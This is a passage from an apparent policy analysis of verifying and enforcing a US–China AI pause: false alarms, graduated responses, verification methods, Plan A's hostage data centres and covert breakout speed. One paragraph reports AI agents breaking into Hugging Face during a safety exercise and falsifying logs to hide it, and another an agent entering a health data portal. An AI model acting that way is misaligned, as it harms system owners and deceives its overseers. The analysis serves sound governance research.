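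An experiment on one Nvidia chip illustrates both problems. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) measured the electric current the chip drew and tested whether a monitor could recognise when the chip was doing something other than its declared work. During 8.8 hours of declared work, the monitor raised one false alarm. One event is too few to establish a rate, but if that frequency held, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors would have to filter and combine these signals before anyone considered accusing a government.

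Kimpson also tested what happens if inspectors forget to record one kind of permitted work when they set up the monitor. Without a record of the chip's idle state, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip sat idle. Kimpson points out that such a gap can arise without anyone cheating. This fault is easy to notice because the alarm is almost constant, but a system that misread some rare kind of research would be much harder to correct.

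*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) rates each method by how often it raises false alarms, as well as by how likely it is to detect a violation quickly. But the harm from a false alarm comes from how governments respond to it, which researchers have studied less than how often false alarms occur. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification and enforcement methods, stops at detection and leaves the response for others to specify.

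### How false alarms lead to missed violations

Officials who investigate repeated false alarms will stop taking alarms seriously. In the earlier example, one alarm from a system that flagged 5% of compliers raised officials' suspicion from 5% to 49%. Suppose that after several embarrassing mistakes, they decide that the system really flags 20% of compliers. The same alarm would then raise their suspicion from 5% to only 19%. They are reasoning correctly if their new estimate is right, but they will also be slower to act when a real violation sets off the alarm.

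Officials might instead wait for two or three alarms in a row before they investigate, which adds a month or two to detection time if checks are monthly. Or they might dismiss half of the alarms as faults. A system that flags 90% of violations would then lead to investigations of only 45% of them, even though its sensors worked as well as before.

A country that planned to cheat could exploit this by repeatedly setting off alarms with unusual but permitted work and letting inspectors clear it each time. When it later broke the rules, the inspectors might assume it was another false alarm.

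People who most fear missed violations therefore also have a reason to want few false alarms. Making the alarm more sensitive catches more violators at first, but the gain may disappear once officials learn to ignore the alarm. The damage comes from alarms that take up ministers' time or become public accusations. Alarms that technicians can resolve in minutes with a routine check matter less.

### Why evidence about AI is easy to misread

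*Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* argues that rivals find it easier to cooperate when preparations for defence look different from preparations for attack. Daley discusses a related comparison by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. A missile silo is large, stays in one place and has few innocent uses, so other countries can monitor it from a distance. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may contain many unrelated trade secrets. Daley places AI data centres between the two, because they are hard to hide but their chips can do either permitted or forbidden work.

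The owner of a cluster may refuse, for commercial or military reasons, to show inspectors what it is computing. A refusal looks much the same whether the owner is protecting a trade secret or hiding a forbidden training run.

A country with better algorithms can also appear to be using hidden chips. MIRI's draft assumes that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a country whose researchers were one year ahead could keep to the limit and still produce a model that its rival thought required three times the permitted computation. The rival might conclude that two-thirds of the training had taken place in secret. The country could clear itself by revealing its algorithms, but it would lose its advantage and might help others break the agreement.

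A similar problem arose in 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that almost matched the best American ones. The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026) reports that a White House official accused Moonshot of illegally obtaining Nvidia chips and using them remotely through Thailand, which the Chinese government disputed. The official may have had direct evidence, and American prosecutors have brought several smuggling cases. But the model's strong performance alone could not have settled whether the accusation was true, because Moonshot might have used smuggled chips, better methods, outputs copied from American models, or some mixture of these.

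A correct finding about what happened can still lead to accusing the wrong party. In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that this happened during a safety exercise and that the agents falsified logs to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had entered a government health data portal.

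No government ordered the Hugging Face attack. But if the agents had entered a Chinese ministry's computers, officials in Beijing would have found a real intrusion by American software and falsified records of it, and could easily have taken it for an American government operation. The White House might have known no more than Beijing did, because a government learns about such events only if the company notices and reports them. Paul Triolo, a China specialist quoted by VOA, said that both countries would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on when to notify each other.

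If an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, a government could have only minutes to decide whether its rival had attacked it, according to The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks*.

### The distillation accusation of April 2026

A dispute between the United States and China partly tests the claim that accusations destroy cooperation. In April 2026, the White House accused foreign entities, "principally based in China", of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American AI models. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a more advanced one. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, said the campaigns used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate,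 industrial-scale campaigns …'*.

The public accusations did not end contacts about AI, which suggests that such accusations don't reliably lead to a breakdown. By May, the Los Angeles Times reported, American and Chinese officials were quietly exploring an emergency channel for AI. Mythos, a powerful new model from Anthropic, had alarmed both governments.

On 8 September, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency repeated the US charge and went further, naming several Chinese companies and saying they had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The next day, China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and described distillation as common practice. It threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese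 companies, but said in the same statement that China was willing to hold talks on AI, according to The Business Times' *China ‘willing’ to hold AI talks with US despite row over models* (2026).

Later that month, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting dangerous incidents. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

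This is good evidence that rivals can publicly accuse each other more than once and still open new channels when both want them. It counts against any version of the argument in which a single accusation is enough to start the spiral. Beijing's ministry also threatened to retaliate against action Washington might take over the accusation, not against the accusation itself.

The dispute is much weaker evidence about an agreement to limit AI. Neither country had paused AI development, so neither could restart it in response, and a Chinese company that hedged against American sanctions was not breaking a promise to Washington. The new dialogue also requires little of either side. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most the relationship could bear. No one can tell what the two governments might have agreed to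 without the dispute.

The accusation may also have been true, in which case the episode shows how a relationship survives a justified complaint. The two governments have no shared way to find out whether it was. The Straits Times notes that they would have to agree on what counts as improper distillation and how to gather and confirm evidence. Without such rules, China could not clear its companies even if they were innocent, and the United States could not prove its case to doubters, so the same accusation could return five months later with nothing settled.

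### The danger of being afraid to accuse

An obvious objection is that a country too afraid of making false accusations invites its rival to cheat. Monitoring cannot deter violations if the government that pays for it always finds a reason to doubt the results.

Jervis thought that a state very aware of the security dilemma was more likely to mistake an aggressor for a frightened neighbour. British leaders in the 1930s assumed that Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of their beliefs about what had caused the First World War. Their policy was well designed to avoid a needless conflict with a country that wanted only security, but Germany wanted more than that. France had made the opposite choice after the First World War, keeping a larger army and moving quickly against signs of German assertiveness. Jervis thought this may have caused needless hostility in the 1920s.

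A defender of the view can answer that a government waiting for strong evidence before ending an agreement need not stay silent. It could raise its suspicion with the other side in private, or ask for another inspection, without threatening to restart its programme. But this takes time, and Jervis's argument for patience applies mainly to states that have time to spare. He argues that states that can withstand being cheated need not act at the first ambiguous sign of danger.

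He compares Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was an island with stable politics and could wait until an enemy had made its intentions clear. Austria had strong neighbours on every side, and by the time it was sure of an attack it would already have been in serious danger. American officials disagreed similarly over whether to rush the development of the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States was far enough ahead to be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead on the hydrogen bomb, while supporters thought a Soviet bomb would make catastrophe almost certain.

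A country that could catch up after a rival's breakout is in Britain's position and can demand strong evidence before it accuses anyone, but the same patience could be fatal to a country in Austria's position, which would lose everything within a few months. Jervis considers it best for a state to lose little if others cheat on an arms agreement but a lot in the long run if the agreement collapses. The state can then wait for better evidence, and it has a strong reason not to cheat.

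## The view that agreements should make both errors cheaper

Geography and politics partly decide whether a state can safely be as patient as Jervis recommends, but the terms of an agreement can help too. A cap on chips gives everyone longer to react. With a right to inspect a suspicious building within a day, a worried government can check it instead of keeping quiet or starting a race. On this view, deciding whether false alarms or missed violations are worse matters less than writing an agreement in which neither is ruinous.

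Negotiators can try to lengthen breakout time, shorten response time, improve the evidence or reduce the harm from a mistaken response. A measure that helps with one often hurts another, so negotiators have to consider all four together.

### Lengthening breakout time

Gan estimates how much time a leader would gain by slowing a follower in different ways. The last column assumes that the leader pauses alone for as long as it can without being overtaken, and that the danger ends when the first country completes the takeoff.

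| Change to the follower | Catch-up time | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 29% |
| Research capacity grows half as fast | 13.3 months | 24% |
| Its own research is 25% slower | 13.5 months | 24% |
| Ideas diffuse from the leader half as fast | 14.9 months | 18% |

Halving diffusion adds 2.9 months, the largest gain, because Gan's follower learns mostly from the leader. A country that relied more on its own research would be slowed less by a cut in diffusion and more by limits on its chips. Gan does not estimate the cost or feasibility of any of these measures.

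IFP, an American think tank, recommends practical versions of these measures that the United States could adopt without a treaty. It wants the government to close gaps in its controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, help companies stop rivals from distilling their models, and agree on security standards that protect model weights from theft.

But one-sided measures can make a treaty harder to sustain. In Gan's main example, the two countries expect equal shares of strategic control if they race, and they can sustain cooperation until month 18.9. If the leader instead expects 60%, cooperation lasts only until month 2.9. The follower's share is smaller, so it gains less from cooperating and has more to gain from a successful breakout.

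A cap that binds both countries avoids this problem. In Gan's model, the window shrinks during a pause only because both sides keep adding chips. If both froze their stocks on the first day, the model's equations imply that the catch-up time would be 12 months if the violator started adding chips again as soon as it broke out, and about 15 months if it couldn't, no matter how late the breakout began. But a freeze would also prevent all the permitted work that the extra chips would have done, including safety research.

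Slowing the spread of algorithms has a different drawback, because secrecy also hides violations. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote Plan A, explains in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that the plan would instead require AI projects to publish their research, which would let other countries catch up with the leader. In Gan's model, a rival that has caught up needs no time to pass the frontier. Plan A therefore gives up the warning time that a lead provides and depends on quick detection and response.

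### Matching the response to the evidence

Restarting is the only response in Gan's game, but an agreement can allow milder ones. Daley proposes a rapid process for challenging suspicious activity, followed by graduated consequences, and MIRI's draft agreement has a similar series of steps.

The example below uses invented numbers. Suppose a government would lose 100 units from an unanswered violation. Each step does some harm if the other country is innocent and prevents some of that loss if the other country is cheating.

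| Step | Harm if innocent | Loss avoided if cheating | Better than waiting above | Better than the row above it when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for an explanation | 0.1 | 5 | 2% | – |
| Inspect the site at short notice | 1 | 30 | 3% | 3.5% |
| Suspend benefits such as market access | 10 | 50 | 17% | 31% |
| Disable or destroy the data centre | 60 | 80 | 43% | 63% |

The fourth column gives the action threshold for each step. The last column applies the same rule to the difference between neighbouring rows. Suspending benefits does 9 more units of harm to an innocent country than inspecting it, and avoids 20 more units of loss from a cheat, so the threshold for suspending rather than inspecting is 9 ÷ (9 + 20), or 31%. A government that is 20% sure of a violation would do better to suspend benefits than to wait, but inspecting would be better still.

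In the earlier example, one alarm raised a government's suspicion from 5% to 49%. If its only option were to race, which is justified only above 79%, it would have to do nothing. With these steps available, it could suspend benefits and demand an inspection. Even its initial 5% suspicion would justify an inspection, which is an argument for routine inspections.

An inspection also gives the government better evidence for deciding what to do next. Suppose inspectors find signs of a violation at 60% of guilty sites and mistakenly at 2% of innocent ones. Finding such signs would raise the government's suspicion from 49% to 97%, which is enough to justify force. A clean inspection would lower it to 28%, which supports more inspections but no longer supports suspending benefits. The government could then restore market access, but it could not undo a strike.

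The main problem with gradual escalation is that it takes time. Suppose a violation is detected three months after it starts. The accused country then has a week to reply, an inspection takes a month, the country loses benefits for three months to give it time to change its mind, and disabling the data centre takes two weeks. The violation ends after almost eight months. That is soon enough to stop a breakout in the first year of Gan's pause, but too late to stop one that begins at month 24 and takes 5.74 months.

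Starting the suspension and the inspection on the day of the alarm would save only about five weeks. The government could finish in time, in under five months, if it skipped the suspension, but it would then have to choose between inspection and force. With these numbers, force becomes the better choice at 54% instead of 63%. A short breakout time therefore pushes governments towards force on weaker evidence, so a cap on chips is useful even to people who worry mainly about false accusations.

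### Six kinds of evidence

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes six largely independent ways to check what states do with thousands of AI chips over several months.

| Approach | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep a record of their activity for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems; a party may not trust the chip's supplier |
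| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate total computation, and trusted chips rerun parts of the declared work | Unsolved technical problems; probably needs separate trusted clusters |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
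| Interviews with staff | Inspectors look for inconsistencies | Some people can lie without being caught |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted signals | Hard for third parties to check |

RAND's researchers think a full version of each approach could verify compliance by itself. The three that rely on people need little preparation, but violators can probably get around the devices until engineers make substantial progress. Kimpson's experiment with the current drawn by a single chip was an early test of the sensor approach.

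If the approaches really are independent, the benefit of combining them is easy to calculate. Suppose each flags half of all violators and 5% of compliers.

| Rule for raising the alarm | Violators flagged | Compliers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One approach used alone | 50% | 5% |
| Any one of the six | 98% | 26% |
| At least two of the six | 89% | 3.3% |
| At least three of the six | 66% | 0.2% |

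Requiring any two of the six approaches to flag a violation produces fewer false alarms and fewer missed violations than relying on one. But one trick may defeat several approaches. A small, loyal team could keep its secret from both whistleblower programmes and interviewers, and a site full of smuggled chips might have no monitoring devices. If the six approaches worked like only three independent ones, requiring two of them would flag 0.7% of compliers and 50% of violators, so false alarms would be rarer than with a single approach, but inspectors would miss just as many violations.

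Most of this equipment also doesn't exist yet. But *Verification for International AI Governance* forecasts that states could verify data-centre rules within a few years. This is fairly encouraging because the forecast rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to spread training across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. Kokotajlo's team expects the first verification hardware to cost less than $10 billion and to add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of each new data centre, according to 80,000 Hours. To speed up the engineering, IFP proposes shared hardware testbeds, prize competitions and a demonstration data centre that outsiders can fully verify.

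### The secrets that inspectors could learn

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Daley draws on, argue that arms control is rare because the access that reassures a rival can also reveal weaknesses it could exploit in a later war. An inspector checking whether a training run stayed below a limit might ask about chip stocks, network traffic and the workload itself. The answers could also reveal how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work.

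Inspections do more harm to an innocent country if they expose its secrets. If an inspection in the earlier example did 10 units of harm to an innocent country instead of 1, a government should be 28% sure of a violation, up from 3.5%, before it inspects rather than just asking for an explanation.

The same problem could prevent an agreement from starting. Gan's monitoring cost of 27 per unit covers only resources. If the total cost were above 47 per unit, neither country would pay for enough monitoring to deter a breakout, even at the start of the pause. A security cost about three-quarters as large as the resource cost would therefore rule out the agreement.

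Daley thinks AI will speed up a cycle in which countries restrict access because they fear spying, and the restrictions lead to demands for more access. Better AI tools can recover some of the missing evidence, but they can also extract secrets from data that looks harmless. A series of routine compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a record of chip failures might show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival can also store the data and analyse it again years later with better tools, so a country could become less willing to accept monitoring as monitoring systems improve.

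Daley's main remedy is "filterability": monitoring devices should separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and the inspected country should be able to check what they collected, kept and passed on. Engineers would have to test how much other information leaks when inspectors ask repeated questions or combine the answers with other data. Daley cites work that measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but considers it unproven that a whole monitoring system could do the same against a hostile state.

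Daley also wants technical experts to test the equipment together before governments settle their negotiating positions. A precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that went into the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI would need much shorter cycles of development and testing. A panel that all sides trust could also test claims about how a country might cheat and publish how uncertain its conclusions are, without revealing the method of cheating. Opponents of an agreement would then find it harder to raise a new engineering doubt each time a deal came close. Daley expects these measures to slow the cycle of suspicion, but not to end it.

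*Verification for International AI Governance* also recommends keeping AI data centres away from sensitive sites where possible. Inspectors could then visit a commercial data centre without also seeing a military base, but distance wouldn't help where the same chips serve both customers and the armed forces.

### Deciding what follows detection

In "After Detection—What?", a 1961 article in *Foreign Affairs*, the American strategist Fred Iklé argued that the ability to detect violations is not enough, because a potential violator must also expect an effective response. A government that has good evidence but spends months arguing about what to do gains little from its inspectors.

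In Gan's model, each month that the leader needs to restart its programme shortens the agreement by about four months.

The margin is much smaller when the countries are nearly equal. A follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, so the countries cannot sustain an agreement at Gan's baseline monitoring cost. At half that cost, they could begin one only if restarting took less than a month.

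Negotiators could save some of this time by settling in advance which findings allow which responses, who decides and by what deadline. They could also prepare the response itself, so that a government only has to give the order.

### Plan A's hostage data centres

Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, takes preparation further than any other proposal discussed here. Under the plan, inspectors would monitor almost all AI chips, including an estimated 98.5% of existing ones, according to *Introducing Plan A*. If the deal collapsed, the chips added under it could speed up the race that followed. In Kokotajlo's example, a country that is one year from superintelligence in 2029 might be a month away by 2033 because of extra chips and further progress.

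Kokotajlo therefore wants the United States and China to build their new data centres so that each can destroy the other's. They could design the chips to stop working unless the rival country keeps sending them codes. If either side worried about the chips being hacked, it could rely on location instead. The United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada, so each could seize the other's data centres without attacking its home territory. Kokotajlo expects the staff would destroy their own chips to stop the enemy from getting them, which would have the same result. Both countries would be left with roughly the computing power they had before the deal.

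AI projects would publish their research logs in real time so that violations could be found quickly. Kokotajlo prefers this to monthly visits by government auditors, who could be fooled and would leave a developer unobserved for weeks between visits.

The arrangement could cut response time to days or less, and it would slow any race that followed a breakdown. It would not make a false alarm less harmful. The accused country would probably retaliate, so both countries would lose years of investment over a violation that had not happened. Kokotajlo accepts this drawback because he wants destruction to be a last resort.

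Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* doubts that even days would be fast enough. By its calculation, computing power in the Plan A scenario grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes a takeoff about five times as fast. A takeoff that would have taken a year before the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A violator might finish before its rival noticed, or copy its model elsewhere just before losing the data centre. It could also send troops to defend the site.

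A victim might also decide not to respond. The fear of retaliation that stops countries from launching nuclear missiles could, under Plan A, stop a victim from destroying a violator's data centres, because it would lose its own in return. Forethought adds that the violator could quickly rebuild its data centres with its chip factories and robots. The victim would therefore have to destroy those too and expect to lose its own, which by then could mean the loss of most of both countries' physical economies. Its government might hesitate for days before deciding whether to respond.

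Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could order the destruction without human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but nobody could stop an attack triggered by a false alarm. If the system checked one country every day for ten years, it would have to be wrong less than once in about 35,000 checks to keep the chance of a mistaken attack below 10%. The monitor in Kimpson's experiment raised a false alarm on one chip within nine hours, so that standard is far from being met.

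Other critics worry that a government might be too willing to destroy the data centres. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique posted online, points out that a country could do so for reasons unrelated to AI safety. China might, for instance, if its economy depended less on AI chips than America's did. Forethought's figures suggest that the United States could be tempted too. In Plan A's version of 2040, China has more than half as much computing power as the United States, but it would have only a tenth as much if both sides were left with their pre-deal stocks.

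The arrangement may also reward whoever moves first. Forethought expects a violator to prepare an attack on its rival's data centres, to be launched if the violator is caught. A rival that suspected this would have a reason to strike before it was sure. According to the online critique, radar can detect a missile launch, but the only sign of a dangerous AI project might be a disagreement among experts. This makes a first strike a greater danger than the comparison with nuclear deterrence suggests.

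Plan A also says little about what governments should do before they destroy anything. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes a breakthrough in 2031 that could let AI systems keep learning while people use them. American regulators want to ban the technique and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents bargain and threaten each other over the phone until they agree on a ban. According to the online critique, neither country would put its economy at the other's mercy without better rules for settling disputes. One of Plan A's authors replied that the team would welcome a better procedure, but that even this loose arrangement would be better than no deal.

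If the coded chips could start again once the codes resumed, they could supply one of the missing steps: a country could switch off a suspicious data centre for a week while inspectors looked inside. Suppose that in the earlier example this did 15 units of harm to an innocent country and avoided 70 units of loss from a cheat. The switch-off would be better than inspection alone once the probability of a violation passed 26%, and permanent destruction would be justified only above 82%, up from 63%. But a temporary switch-off would also be an easy way to apply pressure in a dispute over trade or Taiwan, so the agreement would need to limit when either side could use it.

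Forethought's author leans towards halting the construction of chips and chip factories instead, and letting AI improve slowly through better software. This would keep breakout time longer, but better software is more likely than hardware to leak to secret projects, and the resulting systems could be harder to make safe. The author is unsure which approach is safer, but would start with the limit on chips because it is easier to reverse. Governments can add chips later if detection and shutdown prove reliable, but they will be very reluctant to destroy chips that their economies depend on.

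## How fast a covert AI project could move

How long a government can wait for better evidence depends partly on how fast a secret AI project could move. The AI Futures Project, which wrote Plan A, expects such a project to take more than a decade, mainly because it would have few chips. Critics reply that good ideas could make up for a shortage of chips, and that a country breaking the deal openly would not have a shortage.

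### What the AI Futures Project estimates

*AI 2040* presents a scenario in which superintelligence arrives in 2030 without a deal. A deal would aim to delay it until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). A covert project would therefore have about ten years to beat the official timetable.

The group imagines that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal takes effect. If both governments act competently, it estimates that China could, without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, hold between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power when the deal begins. It gives an 80% chance that the true share falls in this range. Careless American officials would make a larger share more likely.

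Because this diversion happens before any agreement exists, inspectors could not catch the violator moving the chips. They would have to find the hidden site instead.

The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so the interval runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The group's median estimate is about 1.5 million, before accounting for the chance of detection. But the AI Futures Project told readers that the Chinese covert project in one branch of the scenario has only about 500,000. *Introducing Plan A* uses a hidden share of 1.5%, just above the interval's upper end of 1.4%, and still reports that the project would need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive advantage.

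One reader worked out that the covert project in that branch surpasses human scientists in every field in about 2043 and reaches superintelligence in about 2044. The group thinks a covert project has around a 10% chance of reaching the first milestone undetected before 2040. It thinks the deal is five times as likely, at about 50%, to dissolve or badly degrade in the same period.

### How a year's work could take 14 years

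The same reader was baffled that a covert project would need more than ten years to finish what the leading companies could have done in one. The group answered that computing power drives progress and the covert project would have very little of it.

A rough calculation, separate from the group's own model, supports this. About half of the 200 million H100-equivalents would be doing AI research, so a project with 500,000 has 1/200 of the world's research computing power. Gan assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of the computing power behind it. The square root of 200 is about 14, so the covert project would need about 14 years to do the research the world would do in one.

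The square root is only an assumption. More generally, the number of years needed is

**(world research compute ÷ covert compute)^ε**

where ε measures how much the pace of research depends on compute. Gan's square root corresponds to an ε of 0.5. Forethought cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project that ten times the compute makes a takeoff about five times as fast, which implies an ε of about 0.7. If ε is 0.3, ten times the compute only doubles the pace, as might happen if research depended mostly on good ideas.

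| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of world total | Years for one year's work, ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.1% | 6 | 22 | 78 |
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 5 | 14 | 41 |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 4 | 8 | 19 |
| 2.8 million | 1.4% | 3 | 6 | 12 |

Three years, a decade and forty years are therefore all reasonable figures. The choice of ε matters more than the number of chips across most of the interval. With an ε of 0.7, which the group's own estimate implies, a project with 500,000 chips would take 41 years, about three times as long as in the scenario. Presumably the covert project in the group's model has some help besides its chips, such as ideas from published research.

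The calculation also treats all the world's AI research as one project. But companies repeat much of each other's work, so a year of frontier progress may take only a fraction of the world's research compute. If the leading company has a tenth of that compute and could make the same progress alone, the covert project would have 1/20 of the relevant compute. At an ε of 0.5, it would then need about four and a half years to match a year of frontier progress.

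Worn-out chips would slow a covert project down. In a discussion hosted by the AI Futures Project, a critic of Plan A said that most AI chips probably break after about five years of use, and asked what a covert project would do if it couldn't buy replacements. If chips fail at random after five years on average and can't be replaced, a project that started with 500,000 would never complete more than about 70% of a year's work. A project with 1.5 million would finish in 17 years instead of eight, and one with 2.8 million in nine years instead of six. The five-year figure is the critic's impression, not a measurement, but chip failures would still slow a 14-year project even if chips lasted much longer.

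A slow project also gives inspectors more chances to find it. If they had a 10% chance of discovering it each year, a 14-year project would stay hidden to the end about 23% of the time, and a three-year project about 73% of the time. The same critic thought it over 70% likely that spies would uncover a covert project in a world serious enough to scrap its chip factories.

### When the official projects help the secret one

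Plan A would require AI companies to publish their research, so a covert project could read about every new technique the permitted projects discovered. How much this would help the covert project depends on how much regulators manage to slow research.

Suppose public research continues at some fraction of its old pace and the covert project can use all of it. Each year the project would gain that fraction of a year's progress, plus the 1/14 of a year it makes with its own chips.

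| Pace of public research, compared with before the deal | Years for public research to make one year's progress | Years for the covert project |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 8.3 |
| 10% | 10 | 5.9 |
| 25% | 4 | 3.1 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.8 |

Even slow public research shortens the 14 years considerably. When public research is fast, the covert project depends on it almost entirely, and its own work puts it only slightly ahead of everyone else (about three months in the last row).

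Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues hope that compulsory publication will itself slow research, since a company gains less from a discovery that its competitors can copy. But publishing can also attract researchers who want credit for their work. One reader reported that Romeo, a member of the team, said on a podcast that he found this argument compelling and agreed that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

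The critic who raised the problem of worn-out chips expects regulation to slow AI progress by a factor of two at most, the case shown in the last row of the table. He imagines an Indian company publishing a vague paper about making its AI smoother to use. Academics suspect that the model has also become smarter, but ordinary tests don't show it. The American regulator has 200 staff, who also have to answer complaints about bias and about an ocean data centre harming fish. By the time it has talked to its Indian counterpart, European and American companies have copied the technique and nobody wants a diplomatic fight.

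A defender of Plan A could answer that a covert project would struggle to use most of what it read. One participant estimated, without giving evidence, that around 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. If the covert project could use only the other 10%, halving the pace of public research would have the same effect as in the first row, and a year's work would still take about eight years.

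Better algorithms also let the covert project do more with the chips it already has. MIRI's draft agreement assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a project with 500,000 chips could, after less than five years, train anything that would have taken 100 million chips at the start. If a deal cut the yearly improvement to a factor of 1.5, reaching that point would take 13 years. Plan A's estimate of more than a decade therefore seems to depend on algorithms improving much more slowly than they do now.

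### A surprise method or a stolen model

A sudden breakthrough would be harder to plan for than steady improvement. Some critics of Plan A expect researchers to discover, and probably publish, an algorithm that could produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Limits on giant data centres would then do little good.

There is no obvious physical reason why this couldn't happen. One rough estimate is that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations a second. An H100 can do at least that many, so 500,000 of them would have the raw capacity of at least half a million brains. The estimate for the brain is very uncertain, and nobody knows how to make chips learn as efficiently as people do, but the covert project's hardware looks less inadequate when compared with human brains than with the world's data centres.

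The AI Futures Project replies that breakthroughs of this kind, which work on far less compute than the leading models use, have been rare. People have thought about brain-like designs for a long time without success. This track record is reasonable evidence about the next few years, but weaker evidence about the late 2030s, when millions of AI systems would be working at the level of top human experts under Plan A. Even with close supervision of their research, they might find something that human researchers had missed.

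Keeping such a discovery secret would not obviously help either. In the AI Futures Project discussion, a critic who favoured secrecy suggested that the United States and China station officials in each other's laboratories. Another participant pointed out that both governments would then learn of any breakthrough, and they are the two parties most able to use it in secret.

A covert project might also skip most of the work by stealing a permitted model. Under Plan A, AI at the level of top experts becomes widely available in the mid-2030s, about eight years before the covert project builds its own. The reader who questioned the 2043 date asked why a violator wouldn't start from the permitted AI and only "finish the last mile".

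The group answers that companies would monitor how people used these systems, making it very hard for a violator to use them for forbidden research. A violator that had the weights could avoid this monitoring by running the model on its own chips. *Introducing Plan A* says that the data centres' outside connections would be so slow that copying the weights over the network would take decades, and that guards would search people for storage devices.

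If those defences failed, the covert project could finish much sooner. In the scenario, it takes about a year to go from AI that surpasses human scientists to superintelligence. If it stole an AI of that level in 2035 and kept the same pace, it would finish in about 2036 instead of 2044. This is a rough inference from the scenario's dates, but it suggests that a decade-long breakout time depends at least as much on protecting model weights as on counting chips.

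### Breaking the deal in the open

A country that broke the deal openly would keep its declared data centres and use all of them for forbidden research. Tom Davidson of Forethought calls the chips that accumulate during the deal "dry tinder", because if the deal collapsed, they could set off a much faster race than the one it prevented. His estimates of how much shorter a takeoff could become, described earlier, use an ε of about 0.7. Using Gan's square root instead gives a less extreme result.

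| | Growth in compute since the pause began | Length of a one-year takeoff, Forethought's calculation | Length with Gan's square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100-fold | 2 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000-fold | 14 hours | 4 days |

The lower estimates would still leave very little time for diplomacy. Nobody has observed how research responds to 10,000 times as much compute, so the 2040 figures are particularly speculative. Experiments take time to run, and a project might not be able to use so many chips at once. But Forethought notes that ideas for better software would also accumulate unused during the pause, which would speed up the race further.

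In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo accepted the basic point. He said that if the deal broke down, countries might resume the race with 10 or even 100 times as much compute as they would otherwise have had. He proposed the hostage data centres to address this problem.

Covert projects are the main reason Plan A lets compute grow. A secret project gets new algorithms but generally not new chips, so Plan A favours improving AI through more chips. A covert project that stays at 500,000 chips falls further behind with every data centre the official projects build, which gives inspectors more time to deal with it. But each new data centre also shortens the time an overt breakout would take, so inspectors have less time to deal with an open violator.

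Some critics would rather cap the supply of chips and let algorithms improve. One participant in the AI Futures Project discussion thought heavy restrictions on compute could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. The critic who worried about regulators would go further and dismantle the chip factories and the machines that supply them. He guessed that countries would then need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the supply chain and train leading models again.

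Kokotajlo thought this might be as good as Plan A, but pointed out that it would make a small covert project more important. In a world full of data centres, a hidden project with 100,000 chips would add little to a country's power. In a world that had scrapped its chips, the same project might have improved its algorithms by a factor of 10 or 100 by 2040. Its chips could then do as much as one to ten million chips could in 2030, and it might be only a few years from automating AI research. The critic replied that the project would still have to build robots and factories before it could do much with its AI, and that other countries would probably notice.

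### Evidence on the speed of takeoff

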